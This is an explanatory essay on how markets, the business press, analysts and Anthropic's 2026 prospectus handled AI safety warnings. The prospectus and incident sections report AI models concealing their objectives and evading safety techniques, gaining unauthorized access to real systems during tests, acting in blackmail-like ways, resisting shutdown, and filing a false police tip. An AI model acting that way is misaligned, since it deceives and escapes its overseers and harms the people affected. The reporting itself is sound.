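Higher interest rates usually hurt companies whose profits lie far in the future, such as software companies and chip makers. Yet Adobe rose 5.3%, and Autodesk, which makes design software, rose 7.8%. Both had fallen earlier on fears that AI would undercut them, so they would benefit from a slowdown in AI but not from a rate rise. Oil and bonds also ended the day with smaller moves than the morning's headlines suggested. Brent closed up 1%, and the ten-year rate ended at 4.98%, up from 4.96% on Friday. Industrial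 companies fell 1.4%, which may reflect oil prices, although some of them equip data centers.

SoftBank's fall has a separate explanation, since Altman had just postponed the share sale that would have let the company turn part of its OpenAI stake into cash.

Nvidia had also been falling before the essay appeared. Zheng reports a drop of 8.3% over the five trading days after September 4, ending on Monday, September 14. Without Monday's 3.4% fall, the drop from Tuesday to Friday was about 5%. The resignation may explain some of that drop, but it can't explain Tuesday's trading because Coxon's post came that evening.

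Nvidia's fall on Monday is weak evidence by itself that the warning moved share prices. If its shares tend to move twice as much as the market, the abnormal return was about −2.4%, which is unremarkable for a share this volatile. The pattern across companies is stronger evidence. Chip makers fell in Asia, Europe and the United States, while software companies rose. The cybersecurity companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto and Okta gained between 12% and 14%. A warning about AI agents taking over the internet could easily produce that pattern, but oil or interest rates would not.

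The shares that moved were those that a slowdown or a wave of cyberattacks would affect, so investors were responding to the proposed remedy and to the smaller dangers, not to the risk of extinction. A 10% chance of extinction over ten years is about 1% a year, and extinction would kill every shareholder, so nobody can protect themselves from it by selling Nvidia and buying Adobe.

The effect on prices was also brief. A week later, on September 21, the Nasdaq index closed at a record 27,122, 3% above its level on the Friday before Amodei's essay. Intel rose 12.2% that day, according to The Straits Times' *Nasdaq notches record-high close, AI optimism reignites and US Treasury yields retreat* (2026), and oil prices and bond yields fell. The Brussels Times' *Nasdaq surges to a new record as AI stocks drive Wall Street* (2026) attributes "last week's sell-off" to gloomy warnings from AI executives,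 but also reports that the Nasdaq rose 0.7% that week. The Dow Jones index, which leans less on technology, fell 1.7%.

On November 20, AI shares fell around the world. Meta and Microsoft were both down more than 1% before the US market opened, although the technology giants had served as havens in earlier AI scares, according to Morningstar's *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount* (2026), a Dow Jones report.

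### From warning to trade

Within hours of the warnings, investment writers were discussing which shares to own. Fortune's headline on Monday morning referred to the "AI doomsday trade". Dan Ives, a well-known technology analyst, urged investors on X to "see around the corner". He argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, software companies, Meta and other developers would have time to catch up, and Chinese companies would not slow at all. His argument implies a different explanation of Meta's rise from Luria's, since Meta would gain by building more AI instead of by spending less on it.

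Tiarsmith's column for 24/7 Wall St., an investment site, went further and got the figures wrong. Its summary says Meta jumped 7% and Nvidia dropped 8% after Amodei, Altman and Musk called for a slowdown. The body of the column gives these as changes over the past week, and four of that week's five trading days came before the essay. Microsoft, which the headline lists among the risers, was "roughly flat" over the period. Someone who read only the summary would think the warnings had moved Nvidia more than twice as much as they could have.

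An advertisement for a $39.95-a-month stock research service appears just below that summary. Tiarsmith sensibly cautions, though, that the shift between the two groups of shares would last only if the big spenders revised their plans.

### What the coverage counted

Researchers have found that the industry supplies much of the news about AI. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) studied 760 articles from six British news outlets and found that nearly 60% were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) found that business was one of the main subjects of AI coverage, and that newspapers mentioned benefits more often than risks but described the risks more specifically. Both studies cover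 general news outlets before ChatGPT, so they are only a rough guide to the business press in 2026.

The September coverage closely matches the first finding. Coxon, Hubinger, Amodei, Altman and Musk all worked in the industry or had just left it, and the people who interpreted their words for investors were mostly analysts at banks and brokers. Neither Choe nor Roytburg quotes a safety researcher from outside the companies.

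It matches the second finding less well. One sentence in Choe's 24-paragraph market report explains what might go wrong. That is reasonable for an article about share prices, but many investors would have seen the warnings only in such articles.

Business writers treated the warnings in four ways, sometimes in the same article.

| Treatment | Where it appears | Whose loss counts | What gets little room |
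|---|---|---|---|
| A threat to people | Hubinger's reply, as State of AI quotes it | Everyone's | How uncertain the estimate is |
| A threat to returns | Choe, CBS News, Roytburg | Shareholders', mainly in chip makers | The danger itself |
| A threat to a share sale | Semafor, State of AI | Buyers of Anthropic or OpenAI shares, and the companies | Harm to people who own no shares |
| Marketing | Skeptics whom State of AI describes | Investors and customers who believe the warnings | Whether the warnings are true |

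Treating the warnings as a threat to returns is a version of the cost frame, applied to a whole industry. According to Zheng, Emmanuel Cau, head of European equity strategy at Barclays, said investors were asking whether making AI safer would mean less investment and slower growth. At an event that Monday, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, praised Coxon's courage but said the panic had created a false choice between fast innovation and safety. The week before, Huang had used the advantage frame, saying that cybersecurity would probably be AI's next big use. That view is unsurprising, since Nvidia sells chips both to the companies that attackers target and to the firms that defend them.

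### Whether the warnings are advertising

After the resignation, some people on LinkedIn and elsewhere suggested that the episode was staged ahead of Anthropic's share sale. Coxon had expected this and wrote that the resignation was "not a marketing stunt".

The case for the charge doesn't require anyone to have planned the warnings, because Anthropic hires people who hold these views and can benefit when they speak sincerely. Its reputation for taking danger seriously has helped it stand out from its rivals and attract staff, including Coxon, who joined earlier in 2026 because of it. A warning that AI could soon take over the internet also signals to banks and governments that the company's models are extraordinarily capable. The September warnings required very little sacrifice from the companies' leaders. Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, so Anthropic would not have lost ground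 alone, and Altman made clear that progress would continue.

As advertising, however, Hubinger's words were badly timed and legally dangerous. A company preparing to sell shares has strong reasons to keep quiet. US law restricts what it can say in public outside its prospectus, and its banks do not want buyers to read that it has no plan for its most serious danger. Future plaintiffs could also compare Hubinger's words with the filing. State of AI observes that companies pay to suppress headlines like these, and that Anthropic had issued no response by September 9.

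The beliefs also predate Anthropic. In 2019, two years before the company was founded, Hubinger was the lead author of a paper on how a trained AI system could come to pursue goals its makers never intended. Safety researchers also do not resign only before share sales. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, left in February with a letter saying "the world is in peril".

The charge of promotion is much weaker against the researchers than against the companies. Coxon accused a former employer of recklessness and left the industry, which makes promoting it an unlikely motive. Altman's case is harder to judge. Postponing OpenAI's listing was costly for its early investors, but concern for safety is also a flattering reason for a chief executive to give for a delay.

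The charge that extinction warnings are marketing affects how much a company's own words should count as evidence, but not how large the danger is, since a warning that helps sales may still be true. A better test of those words is whether the company gives something up without waiting for its rivals to do the same. By that standard, Amodei's September essay proved little, and Anthropic's decision in November to delay pretraining its next model is stronger evidence.

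## Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its prospectus on October 26, 2026. Reporters had wondered since September how its lawyers would describe the risk of human extinction to investors.

Anthropic raises safety on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), where it tells buyers that it is a public benefit corporation. Directors of this type of Delaware company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The company also describes a trust that will choose most of its directors and a founders' share that will decide most other votes.

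A buyer therefore learns on the first page that the directors may accept lower profits to protect other people. Microsoft and Alphabet give no such notice and describe harm to society as a danger to their own business. Anthropic's risk factors, which start on page 26, also focus mostly on the company's own potential losses.

### Ninety-three pages

The risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press report. They run to 69,800 words, which would take most people nearly five hours to read, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article. The press usually calls this a third of the filing, but it is 28% of the pages and 29% of the words, using the total of 240,000 words in *Anthropic's IPO filing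 spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026), a Fortune essay.

| Company | Business | Risk factors |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | AI models | 69,800 words on 93 pages |
| Quantinuum | Quantum computers | 50,400 words |
| SpaceX (2026) | Rockets, satellite internet and AI | 38 pages |
| Meta (2012) | Social networks | 15,600 words |

Anthropic's list of risk factors is about four and a half times as long as Meta's, but some of that gap comes from the fourteen years between the two share sales, because companies and their lawyers have been lengthening these lists for years. Quantinuum is the more telling comparison, since its list has 72% as many words as Anthropic's even though few people fear that quantum computers will wipe out humanity. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies share sales, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93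 pages of risks* that sprawling lists are common in such filings.

The length also reflects ordinary business risks. Anthropic warns that it may fail to keep key staff, that it depends on a few large customers and sales channels, and that local opposition to data centers could raise its costs. The length is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous Anthropic thinks its products are.

### How Anthropic words the risk to humanity

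Most newspapers picked out the sentence that begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The concern is that "sufficiently advanced AI systems" could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if they are built or run without proper safeguards. Anthropic adds that the danger is greatest if people misuse or weaponize such systems or let them act with a high degree of autonomy.

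Read literally, this sentence means only that some people are worried, which is uncontroversial. It gives no probability and does not indicate whether the company's management agrees. It also refers to advanced AI in general and does not mention Claude.

Journalists put the prospectus's warning more bluntly. In ABC's subheading, Anthropic says that "its products" could pose the risk, and Mills writes that the company's own technology could put humanity in danger. Nolan's Fortune article, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (2026), refers to the technology the company sells. Someone who saw only the coverage would think that Anthropic had made an admission, but a shareholder who sued over the sentence would find that the company had only passed on a concern.

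As The State of AI had predicted, the lawyers turned extinction into risks of regulation, bad publicity and lawsuits in much of the filing, but they also kept the word "existential". Because the filing includes the phrase "within our organization", Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, can keep saying what he believes without contradicting it.

The phrase is an odd way to refer to the chief executive, though. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%, a much stronger view than the sentence expresses. Amodei also has the most direct responsibility for that sentence, because he signs the registration statement and can be sued personally over it.

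Mowshowitz (2026), a newsletter writer who has long warned about AI risk, puts this complaint first among ten conclusions in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, his close reading of the filing. He says that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it wants to "sound as much as possible like a normal company" while claiming a great mission. The way Anthropic describes its hopes for AI supports him. It writes "We believe" when it predicts that AI will transform every sector of the economy, and it calls AI one of the most consequential technologies in human history, but it presents the danger as a concern that unnamed people have raised.

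The law would also have allowed a sentence beginning "We believe" here, though that wording would have made the shares harder to sell. In Omnicare v. Laborers District Council (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong, but it can mislead buyers if the company leaves out facts that undercut it.

Anthropic kept the wording in its public filing, almost a month after Reuters reported on September 29 that the company planned to use the phrase. The warning does not alarm every reader. The software developer Manton Reece, who quoted the Reuters report, began his reply with "Yawn" and put the risk at 0% (Reece, 2026).

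### Accidents, misuse and losses nobody insures

Most of the AI warnings use the liability frame. Anthropic writes that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" because of misalignment, badly specified goals or self-preservation. The risk for shareholders is damage to the company's reputation and finances.

Ortutay quotes a warning that a serious incident involving any advanced AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry. Anthropic's shareholders are therefore exposed to the carelessness of its rivals, which the company can't control. This gives the company a financial reason, apart from any moral one, to want safety rules that bind everyone.

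The warnings about misuse are more definite than those about extinction, and they concern Anthropic's own products. ABC News quotes the company as saying that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could give meaningful help to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic expects future models to have these abilities too. The Maastricht researchers found no such warning in the filings they read closely. Anthropic also warns of hacking and surveillance by authoritarian governments. Ortutay notes that in September the company said it had blocked people trying to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons.

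Anthropic calls its safeguards "incomplete" and writes that they "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

Anthropic may not be able to insure against the worst outcomes. Nolan quotes the warning that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, from the trade magazine Insurance Business, describes smaller gaps that already exist. Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors, and the company has promised to cover some of other parties' losses without limit. Insurance for its directors and officers is becoming more expensive. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has also sent Anthropic an investigative demand, a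 formal order to hand over information.

Anthropic presents the insurance gap as a danger to the company, but shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth. Mowshowitz says Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand. An accident that did $1 trillion of damage would exceed that more than seven times over, and the business might be worth very little by then. The victims or their governments would pay for the rest. For the public, the insurance gap means that nobody has set aside money to compensate them.

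### The price of going slower

Anthropic acknowledges that its success depends largely on having the most capable models. It also warns that those capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Ortutay quotes Anthropic listing the consequences as safety incidents, intervention by regulators and damage to its reputation. On its face, this warning therefore belongs to the liability frame.

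Together, the two statements imply that if Anthropic waited for its safety work to catch up, it would be selling a weaker model than its competitors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports a plainer warning, that additional safety testing could affect the company's competitive position. None of these statements includes an amount of money or a length of time, which is to be expected in a prospectus, where forecasts have no safe harbor.

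The filing does contain figures that help explain why waiting would be expensive. Mills puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion, and Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion. Some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and missing certain payments could put Anthropic in default on other agreements. But its customers can cut their usage fairly quickly.

If Anthropic paid the $750 billion evenly over ten years, it would pay about $6.3 billion a month, more than its third-quarter revenue of $5.6 billion a month ($16.8 billion in total). The real payments probably start lower and rise, and a delayed model would not stop sales of the current ones. But Anthropic needs its revenue to keep growing to meet these commitments, and a long delay would threaten that growth.

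In the passage Nolan quotes, Anthropic writes that its models produce "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly carry out its research, "including our safety research". If a model were misaligned, it could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into the next model's training. Anthropic adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". Mills reports a related warning that models could produce work faster than human reviewers can check it.

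Mowshowitz reads this process, in which AI speeds up the creation of better AI, as the center of the business plan. He says Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without the process. If he is right, the company says it must pursue the same process that may take its models "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard," in words Ortutay quotes. This is the most important admission in the risk factors, and it is easier to miss than the word "existential" because Anthropic makes it in several places.

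It is less clear whether the company would accept a disadvantage that its rivals did not share. Mowshowitz concludes that it will bring in outside evaluators but will not slow its model development unless the whole industry does. That fits a blog post from the summer, described in Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), in which Anthropic suggested that a slowdown might help the world if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it. But in November the company decided to delay pretraining its next model whatever its rivals did, which counts against his conclusion.

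### Safety as a selling point

The founders' letter to prospective shareholders gives the filing's most positive account of safety. In it, the founders describe Anthropic as "deeply values-driven" and say they started it largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic says it believes developers of the most advanced AI "must invest in safety and alignment" so that the technology spreads responsibly.

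These passages come close to the advantage frame but do not quite adopt it. The first is about why the company exists and the second is about what developers ought to do, and neither names a customer who chose Claude because it was safer. Ortutay connects safety to sales, writing that Anthropic courts business customers by stressing its attention to safety. Alphabet's finance chief went further in February by linking security to revenue growth.

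Legal risk may be part of the reason. A statement that banks buy Claude for its safety would be a claim about the present, and a shareholder could sue if it were untrue. Anthropic would need evidence for it, such as surveys or the reasons customers gave when they signed.

The limited evidence about recent sales doesn't support the claim. Revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing by Anthropic's standards. He attributes the slowdown mostly to the quality of Anthropic's models relative to competitors', saying that users disliked several of them and that OpenAI had a strong rival model. If safety had been the main reason customers chose Claude, weaker models should have hurt growth less.

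Safety has more clearly helped with hiring, though a reputation for safety can also lead staff to leave. According to The State of AI, Jacob Coxon told The Wall Street Journal after resigning that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept moving.

Some critics see the warnings as advertising, and Bloomberg wrote in June that they had long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or presenting its products as so good that they are dangerous. The passage on weapons could be read this way, since a model able to help a weapons maker must know a great deal of science. But the passage could also hurt the company, because families of future victims could use it to show that Anthropic knew about the danger, and it could encourage a regulator to restrict the product.

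### Retaliation for safety positions

Anthropic warns investors that it may be "disproportionately or selectively targeted" because of its positions on AI safety. Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes Axios reporting that the company does not name the president and has no plans to change its behavior. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes similar warnings of "heightened scrutiny" and "disproportionate regulatory action".

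The government had already acted against Anthropic for refusing to let the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because that would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that the government considers a threat to national security.

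Nolan reports that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech. In September a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Both rulings could stand because the department had used two different laws.

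Anthropic tells investors that the dispute could cause it "significant reputational harm" whoever wins. Customers might put off buying its products, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts. Nolan's list of political risks also includes nationalization of the company.

These losses belong to the cost frame when judged by where the money goes and why, because Anthropic would lose sales as a result of its own precautions. Like a liability, though, they come through an official order and a lawsuit. Anthropic is telling shareholders that the government might punish it for taking too much care, whereas companies usually warn that regulators might punish them for taking too little.

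The people protected by Anthropic's refusal, such as Americans the Pentagon might otherwise have used AI to watch, are mostly not shareholders. Anthropic can defend this more easily because it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh outsiders' interests. Accepting a loss to protect outsiders is also some evidence that the company is sincere about safety. Amodei's September essay asked the whole industry to act together, but the refusal cost Anthropic government business that its rivals could still take. The refusal may also have won the company admirers elsewhere, which weakens that evidence.

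In *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*, an Engadget article published a week before the midterm elections, Bonifacic (2026) considers the company right to worry about regulation. Its relations with the administration had not broken down completely. ABC News published a photograph of Amodei beside Trump and Mark Zuckerberg after a meeting on AI at the White House on September 29.

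### Incidents Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic also tells investors about past failures. According to Mills, four of its models got into real outside systems without authorization while the company was testing their hacking abilities. In one case, the model gained administrator privileges and saw a person's private information. Anthropic says it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to escape oversight.

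The company also writes that AI models, including its own, have behaved in ways resembling blackmail, and that some have tried to avoid being shut down. The best-known published examples come from tests set in fictional companies, so nobody was blackmailed. The unauthorized access affected real systems and, in at least one case, a real person.

Such admissions are rare in company filings, where the attackers are usually strangers. Anthropic is describing intrusions by its own products.

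Anthropic's lawyers had a good reason to use the past tense. The company is based in San Francisco, where the Ninth Circuit's rulings against Alphabet and Facebook apply. If it had written that its safeguards "may" fail when it knew they had failed, it would have risked a similar suit, but under the stricter rules that apply to prospectuses.

The disclosure was probably not news to people who follow the company. ABC News linked its article to a story in which Anthropic said its models had hacked three organizations during tests, and these appear to be the same events. Still, an investor who reads only the filing now learns of them. The filing also carries much more legal risk than a blog post, because Anthropic can be sued over its statement that it found no sign of hidden goals if it knew otherwise.

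### SpaceX's shorter list

SpaceX's prospectus, published earlier in 2026, covers xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, as well as rockets and satellite internet. Ortutay counts 38 pages of risk factors in more than 250 pages, or at most 15% of the document. If SpaceX's pages hold as many words as Anthropic's, that is about 28,500 words, two-fifths of Anthropic's total but nearly twice Meta's.

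The companies' businesses explain the difference better than their chief executives' beliefs do. Elon Musk has repeatedly put the chance that AI ends very badly for humanity at 10% to 20%, close to Amodei's range. But Anthropic has little to sell except AI, so an accident that turned the public against the technology would threaten all of its revenue, while SpaceX would still have launches and internet subscribers.

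Mills writes that Anthropic is the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes in a prospectus. If that is right, SpaceX sold shares in an AI developer without a comparable warning. Buyers of those shares may have been told less about the AI industry than Anthropic's investors, although SpaceX's chief executive holds much the same opinion of the danger.

Page counts are still a poor way to compare the two companies' candor, because a short filing could describe past failures frankly and a long one could bury them. Investors would learn more from how each company describes its failures. In a well-known example at xAI, regulators in several countries began investigating Grok in January 2026 after users had it make sexualized pictures of real people without their consent.

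### Candor and legal protection

Mills calls the filing "unusually candid". Brian Mulberry, chief market strategist at Zacks Investment Research, praised the US listing system, telling Ortutay that it requires companies to set out the risks very clearly so that people can decide whether to take part. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of "Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity" Ahead of IPO* (2026), however, says the scope of the risks shows how hard it will be for investors to weigh the technology's promise against its dangers.

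The opposing view is that a long list of risks mainly protects the company that writes it. Sidley Austin's lawyers explain long risk factors in general this way. Another paragraph is easy to add and may defeat a future lawsuit. Mowshowitz supports this view, calling most of Anthropic's filing repetitive boilerplate. Padding also makes the important passages harder to find.

This explains the length well, but it overlooks that a risk factor may help people injured by Anthropic's products. It protects the company from claims by people who bought its shares, but not from claims by people it injures. To win a negligence case, an injured person usually has to show that the company could have foreseen the harm, which is easier if the company has told the SEC that its safeguards are incomplete. Anthropic itself warns, in a passage Chakravorti quotes, that its public statements about AI risks "may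 be used against us in litigation".

The motives probably vary from passage to passage. A general warning about advanced AI gives the company legal cover with little downside, and the sentence about concerns within the organization seems to be that kind of warning. The reports of intrusions during tests, and of models that conceal their objectives, gave rivals, regulators and plaintiffs something specific to use against the company. The law may have required Anthropic to disclose them, but investors also learn the most from them.

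### Harm to the public

Chakravorti, dean of global business at the Fletcher School at Tufts University, acknowledges that the filing covers catastrophe, rogue agents, lost jobs and the concentration of power. He objects that it presents each as a financial risk to Anthropic. He wants the company to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on the harm its products could do to everyone else.

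He draws his examples from a 103-entry register of AI harms that he compiled with the charity Oxfam. They include a person in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud, a Polish doctor whose skills declined through reliance on AI, and a Kenyan worker whose job was to label disturbing material. He says that Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI only once, in passing, and never mentions the loss of skills.

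None of the three cases involves Anthropic, so it is not surprising that its prospectus omits them. The Kenyan worker, for instance, was labeling material for OpenAI. ABC's coverage includes a more relevant example, in which Philadelphia police say an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation in July. A false tip can waste detectives' time or put an innocent person under suspicion, but it would cost a company of Anthropic's size almost nothing unless somebody sued.

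Chakravorti also overstates his case a little. In a passage Nolan quotes, Anthropic writes that AI could concentrate power and wealth in ways that "erode trust, harm society, and destabilize the geopolitical order". The passage covers harm to society as well as to the company, but it is about AI in general and gives readers no way to judge how much of that harm Anthropic's own products might cause.

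Under his proposal, Anthropic would have to report more practical information, namely who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. He argues that investors need this information too, because the productivity gains that customers pay for look larger when nobody counts the cost of checking. This argument is more convincing than his appeal to the company's conscience, since it would make some harm to the public count as material under the existing American standard.

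Such a statement could go in the report that Delaware law requires a public benefit corporation to give its shareholders at least every two years, on how it has served its public purpose and the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti says that Anthropic's disclosures of this kind describe effort rather than results. The law does little to improve them. Only shareholders who own at least 2% of the company or, once it is listed, $2 million worth of shares if that is less, can sue over whether the directors struck the right balance. Someone put under suspicion by a false tip would have no standing to bring such a suit.

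## How analysts and insurers assess AI safety

Anthropic gave investors a list of its risks but did not estimate the cost of any of them. Stock analysts and insurers routinely put prices on uncertain events, so their work should show the financial value of AI safety.

### What an analyst note does

An analyst note starts with a forecast of a company's sales and costs, which gives an estimate of the cash left for shareholders each year. A dollar due in 2036 is worth less than a dollar today, and even less if it may never arrive, so the analyst reduces each future sum using a discount rate, an annual percentage that is higher for riskier companies. The analyst then adds up the results, divides by the number of shares to get a value per share, and uses that to set a target price, usually for a year ahead. A target well above the market price normally means a "buy" rating.

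If cash grows at a steady rate forever, the whole sum reduces to one line:

value = next year's cash ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

A hypothetical AI developer has a billion shares and expects $6 billion of cash next year, growing 4% a year. At a discount rate of 10%, it is worth $6 billion ÷ 0.06 = $100 billion, or $100 a share. Safety could affect several parts of this calculation. All figures here and below are invented.

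| How safety enters | Assumption | Value per share |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | | $100 |
| Lower sales | Extra testing cuts cash by 5% every year | $95 |
| Higher discount rate | 10.5% instead of 10% | $92 |
| Total loss, one-off | A single 1% chance that the company is wiped out | $99 |
| Total loss, every year | A 1% chance each year, forever | $84 |

Raising the discount rate by half a percentage point lowers a valuation more than cutting all future cash flows by 5%. Careful analysts can easily differ by half a point for reasons unrelated to safety, so a reader would struggle to spot a safety adjustment in the rate unless the analyst pointed it out.

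In the last row, roughly the danger Evan Hubinger described in September, the share loses 16% of its value. That is a large loss, but analysts mostly advise clients on which shares to own, and a disaster that would ruin every company barely changes how shares compare. Suppose a second company has the same growth and discount rate, and its share is worth $50. The risk lowers the two shares from $100 and $50 to $84 and $42, so the first is still worth twice the second. A faster-growing company would lose slightly more, because more of its value lies in distant years.

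If the disaster would instead ruin only the first company, for example because its model caused an accident and its customers left, the shares are worth $84 and $50, and the client should care a good deal. Analysts can defend leaving out extinction, but the same defense doesn't work for an accident at a single developer.

### PitchBook's scorecard for Anthropic

PitchBook, a Morningstar subsidiary, sells data on private companies. In June its analyst Harrison Rolfes tried to value Anthropic ahead of the prospectus. In *Anthropic* (2026), he scored the company on five dimensions he had defined in March in *Ranking the AI Giants* (2026).

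| Dimension | Weight | Anthropic, June | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue quality | 25% | 9.2 | Whether customers stay, spend more and sign long contracts |
| Capital efficiency | 20% | 6.5 | Annual sales per dollar raised from investors |
| Governance optionality | 20% | 8.0 | How freely the company can go public, merge or raise money |
| Moat durability | 20% | 9.0 | How well its advantages would hold up against rivals |
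| Compute independence | 15% | 8.0 | Control over the chips and data centers it needs |

The weighted total is 8.2 out of 10, against 4.8 for OpenAI. Safety has no score of its own.

Rolfes defines governance narrowly. A company scores 10 for a clean structure that would let it list its shares immediately, and 1 for structural obstacles or control by a single person. The definition does not include whether the board could stop a dangerous release.

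Rolfes expected Anthropic's governance score of 8.0 to end up between 5.5 and 8.5 once the prospectus was published, the widest range of the five. He didn't yet know whether the founders would hold special voting shares, whether the trust that helps choose directors would keep its role, or whether the conversion to a public benefit corporation was complete. A 5.5 would lower the total from 8.2 to 7.7, and an 8.5 would raise it to 8.3. He also listed founder voting control among the findings that would turn him against the shares, and the prospectus later disclosed a founders' share that decides most votes. The range was a forecast, not PitchBook's verdict on the filing.

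Safety decisions moved the scores in both directions, and in one case keeping a safety promise lowered a company's grade. In March, Rolfes counted Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons against its governance score, then 7. He wrote that the quality of its governance had not declined, but that the government's retaliation had reduced its freedom to make deals. He called the penalty political because OpenAI obtained nearly the same restrictions from the Pentagon within hours.

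A month later, the moat score rose after a different precaution. Anthropic had withheld Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, from general sale and shared it with selected partners. PitchBook's April note, whose title in a Chinese repost translates as *Mythos: The Model Too Valuable to Sell*, raised the score to 10 because Google, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted Anthropic as gatekeeper to something they could not build themselves. This expresses the advantage frame as a score. But the score is based on scarcity, so a company that held a model back only to raise its price would have received the same increase.

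The April note also scored governance at 5 and estimated that one court ruling on the Pentagon dispute could move the total from 7.7 down to 6.0 or up to 8.7. Governance makes up a fifth of the total, so raising its score from 5 to 10 would add one point and bring the total to 8.7. Lowering it to the minimum of 1 would only reduce the total to 6.9, so the 6.0 estimate must also include damage to other scores from a defeat, presumably through lost customers. By June the governance score was back up to 8.0, which Rolfes attributed entirely to corporate structure, without mentioning the dispute.

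### Where the $965 billion came from

The scorecard doesn't feed into Rolfes's valuation, which is a cash calculation like the one above. Anthropic's private investors had just valued it at $965 billion. Using a discount rate of 12% and long-term growth of 3%, he calculated that Anthropic would need $120 billion to $135 billion of free cash in 2030 to justify that price. Dividing the upper figure by 9%, the discount rate minus growth, gives a value of $1.5 trillion in 2030, or about $953 billion today after four years of discounting at 12%.

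Raising the discount rate to 13% to account for safety risk would cut the estimated value by $125 billion, to about $828 billion. Rolfes doesn't say how much of his 12% rate, if any, reflects the risk of an accident.

In his pessimistic scenario, the company is worth $180 billion to $290 billion because gross margins (the share of sales left after the direct cost of running the models) fall below 35%. A loss of trust after a serious accident could do similar damage to sales, but his scenarios don't include one. The tail risks he lists are a market correction, a geopolitical shock and a bad reception for SpaceX's shares, any of which might have delayed the listing.

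In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an interview before the listing, Rolfes was asked about accidents. He called AI models going rogue "a real investment risk" but preferred to treat it as an operational risk that grows as AI agents get more autonomy. He said it would affect investors through legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments or damaged trust among business customers. He also told them to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its best models.

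In the valuation, security costs and slower deployments reduce cash flow, and lost trust reduces growth. He gave no figure for any of them, perhaps because there have been too few accidents to base one on.

### What the banks have published so far

The analysts with the closest view of Anthropic's finances probably haven't published yet. *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports*, a rule from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, requires a bank that helped sell shares in an initial public offering to wait at least ten days after the offering before publishing research. Anthropic is far too large to use the exemption for smaller "emerging growth" companies.

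Banks usually wait 25 days after a company's shares begin trading before they publish research on it, because dealers must give buyers the prospectus during that time and a research note might count as an unapproved substitute. SpaceX's underwriters published on the day this quiet period ended, according to Axios' *Why Wall Street is bullish on SpaceX* (2026). Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, so its quiet period would end on December 14.

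The FINRA rule lets a bank publish research on significant news during the ten-day quiet period if its lawyers approve. If an Anthropic model had caused a serious accident in the first week of trading, the underwriters' analysts could have made safety the subject of their first research on the company.

Analysts at banks that sell a company's shares will probably write favorable first notes about it. The Star's *SpaceX hailed as the next industrial platform* (2026) reports that banks sold SpaceX at $135 a share, and that analysts at many of the same banks soon told clients it should be worth $236 on average. Of the 21 analysts Axios cites, 80% recommended buying. A FINRA rule bars bankers from approving research or promising a good rating, and requires analysts to disclose the banking relationship, but analysts can still be optimistic.

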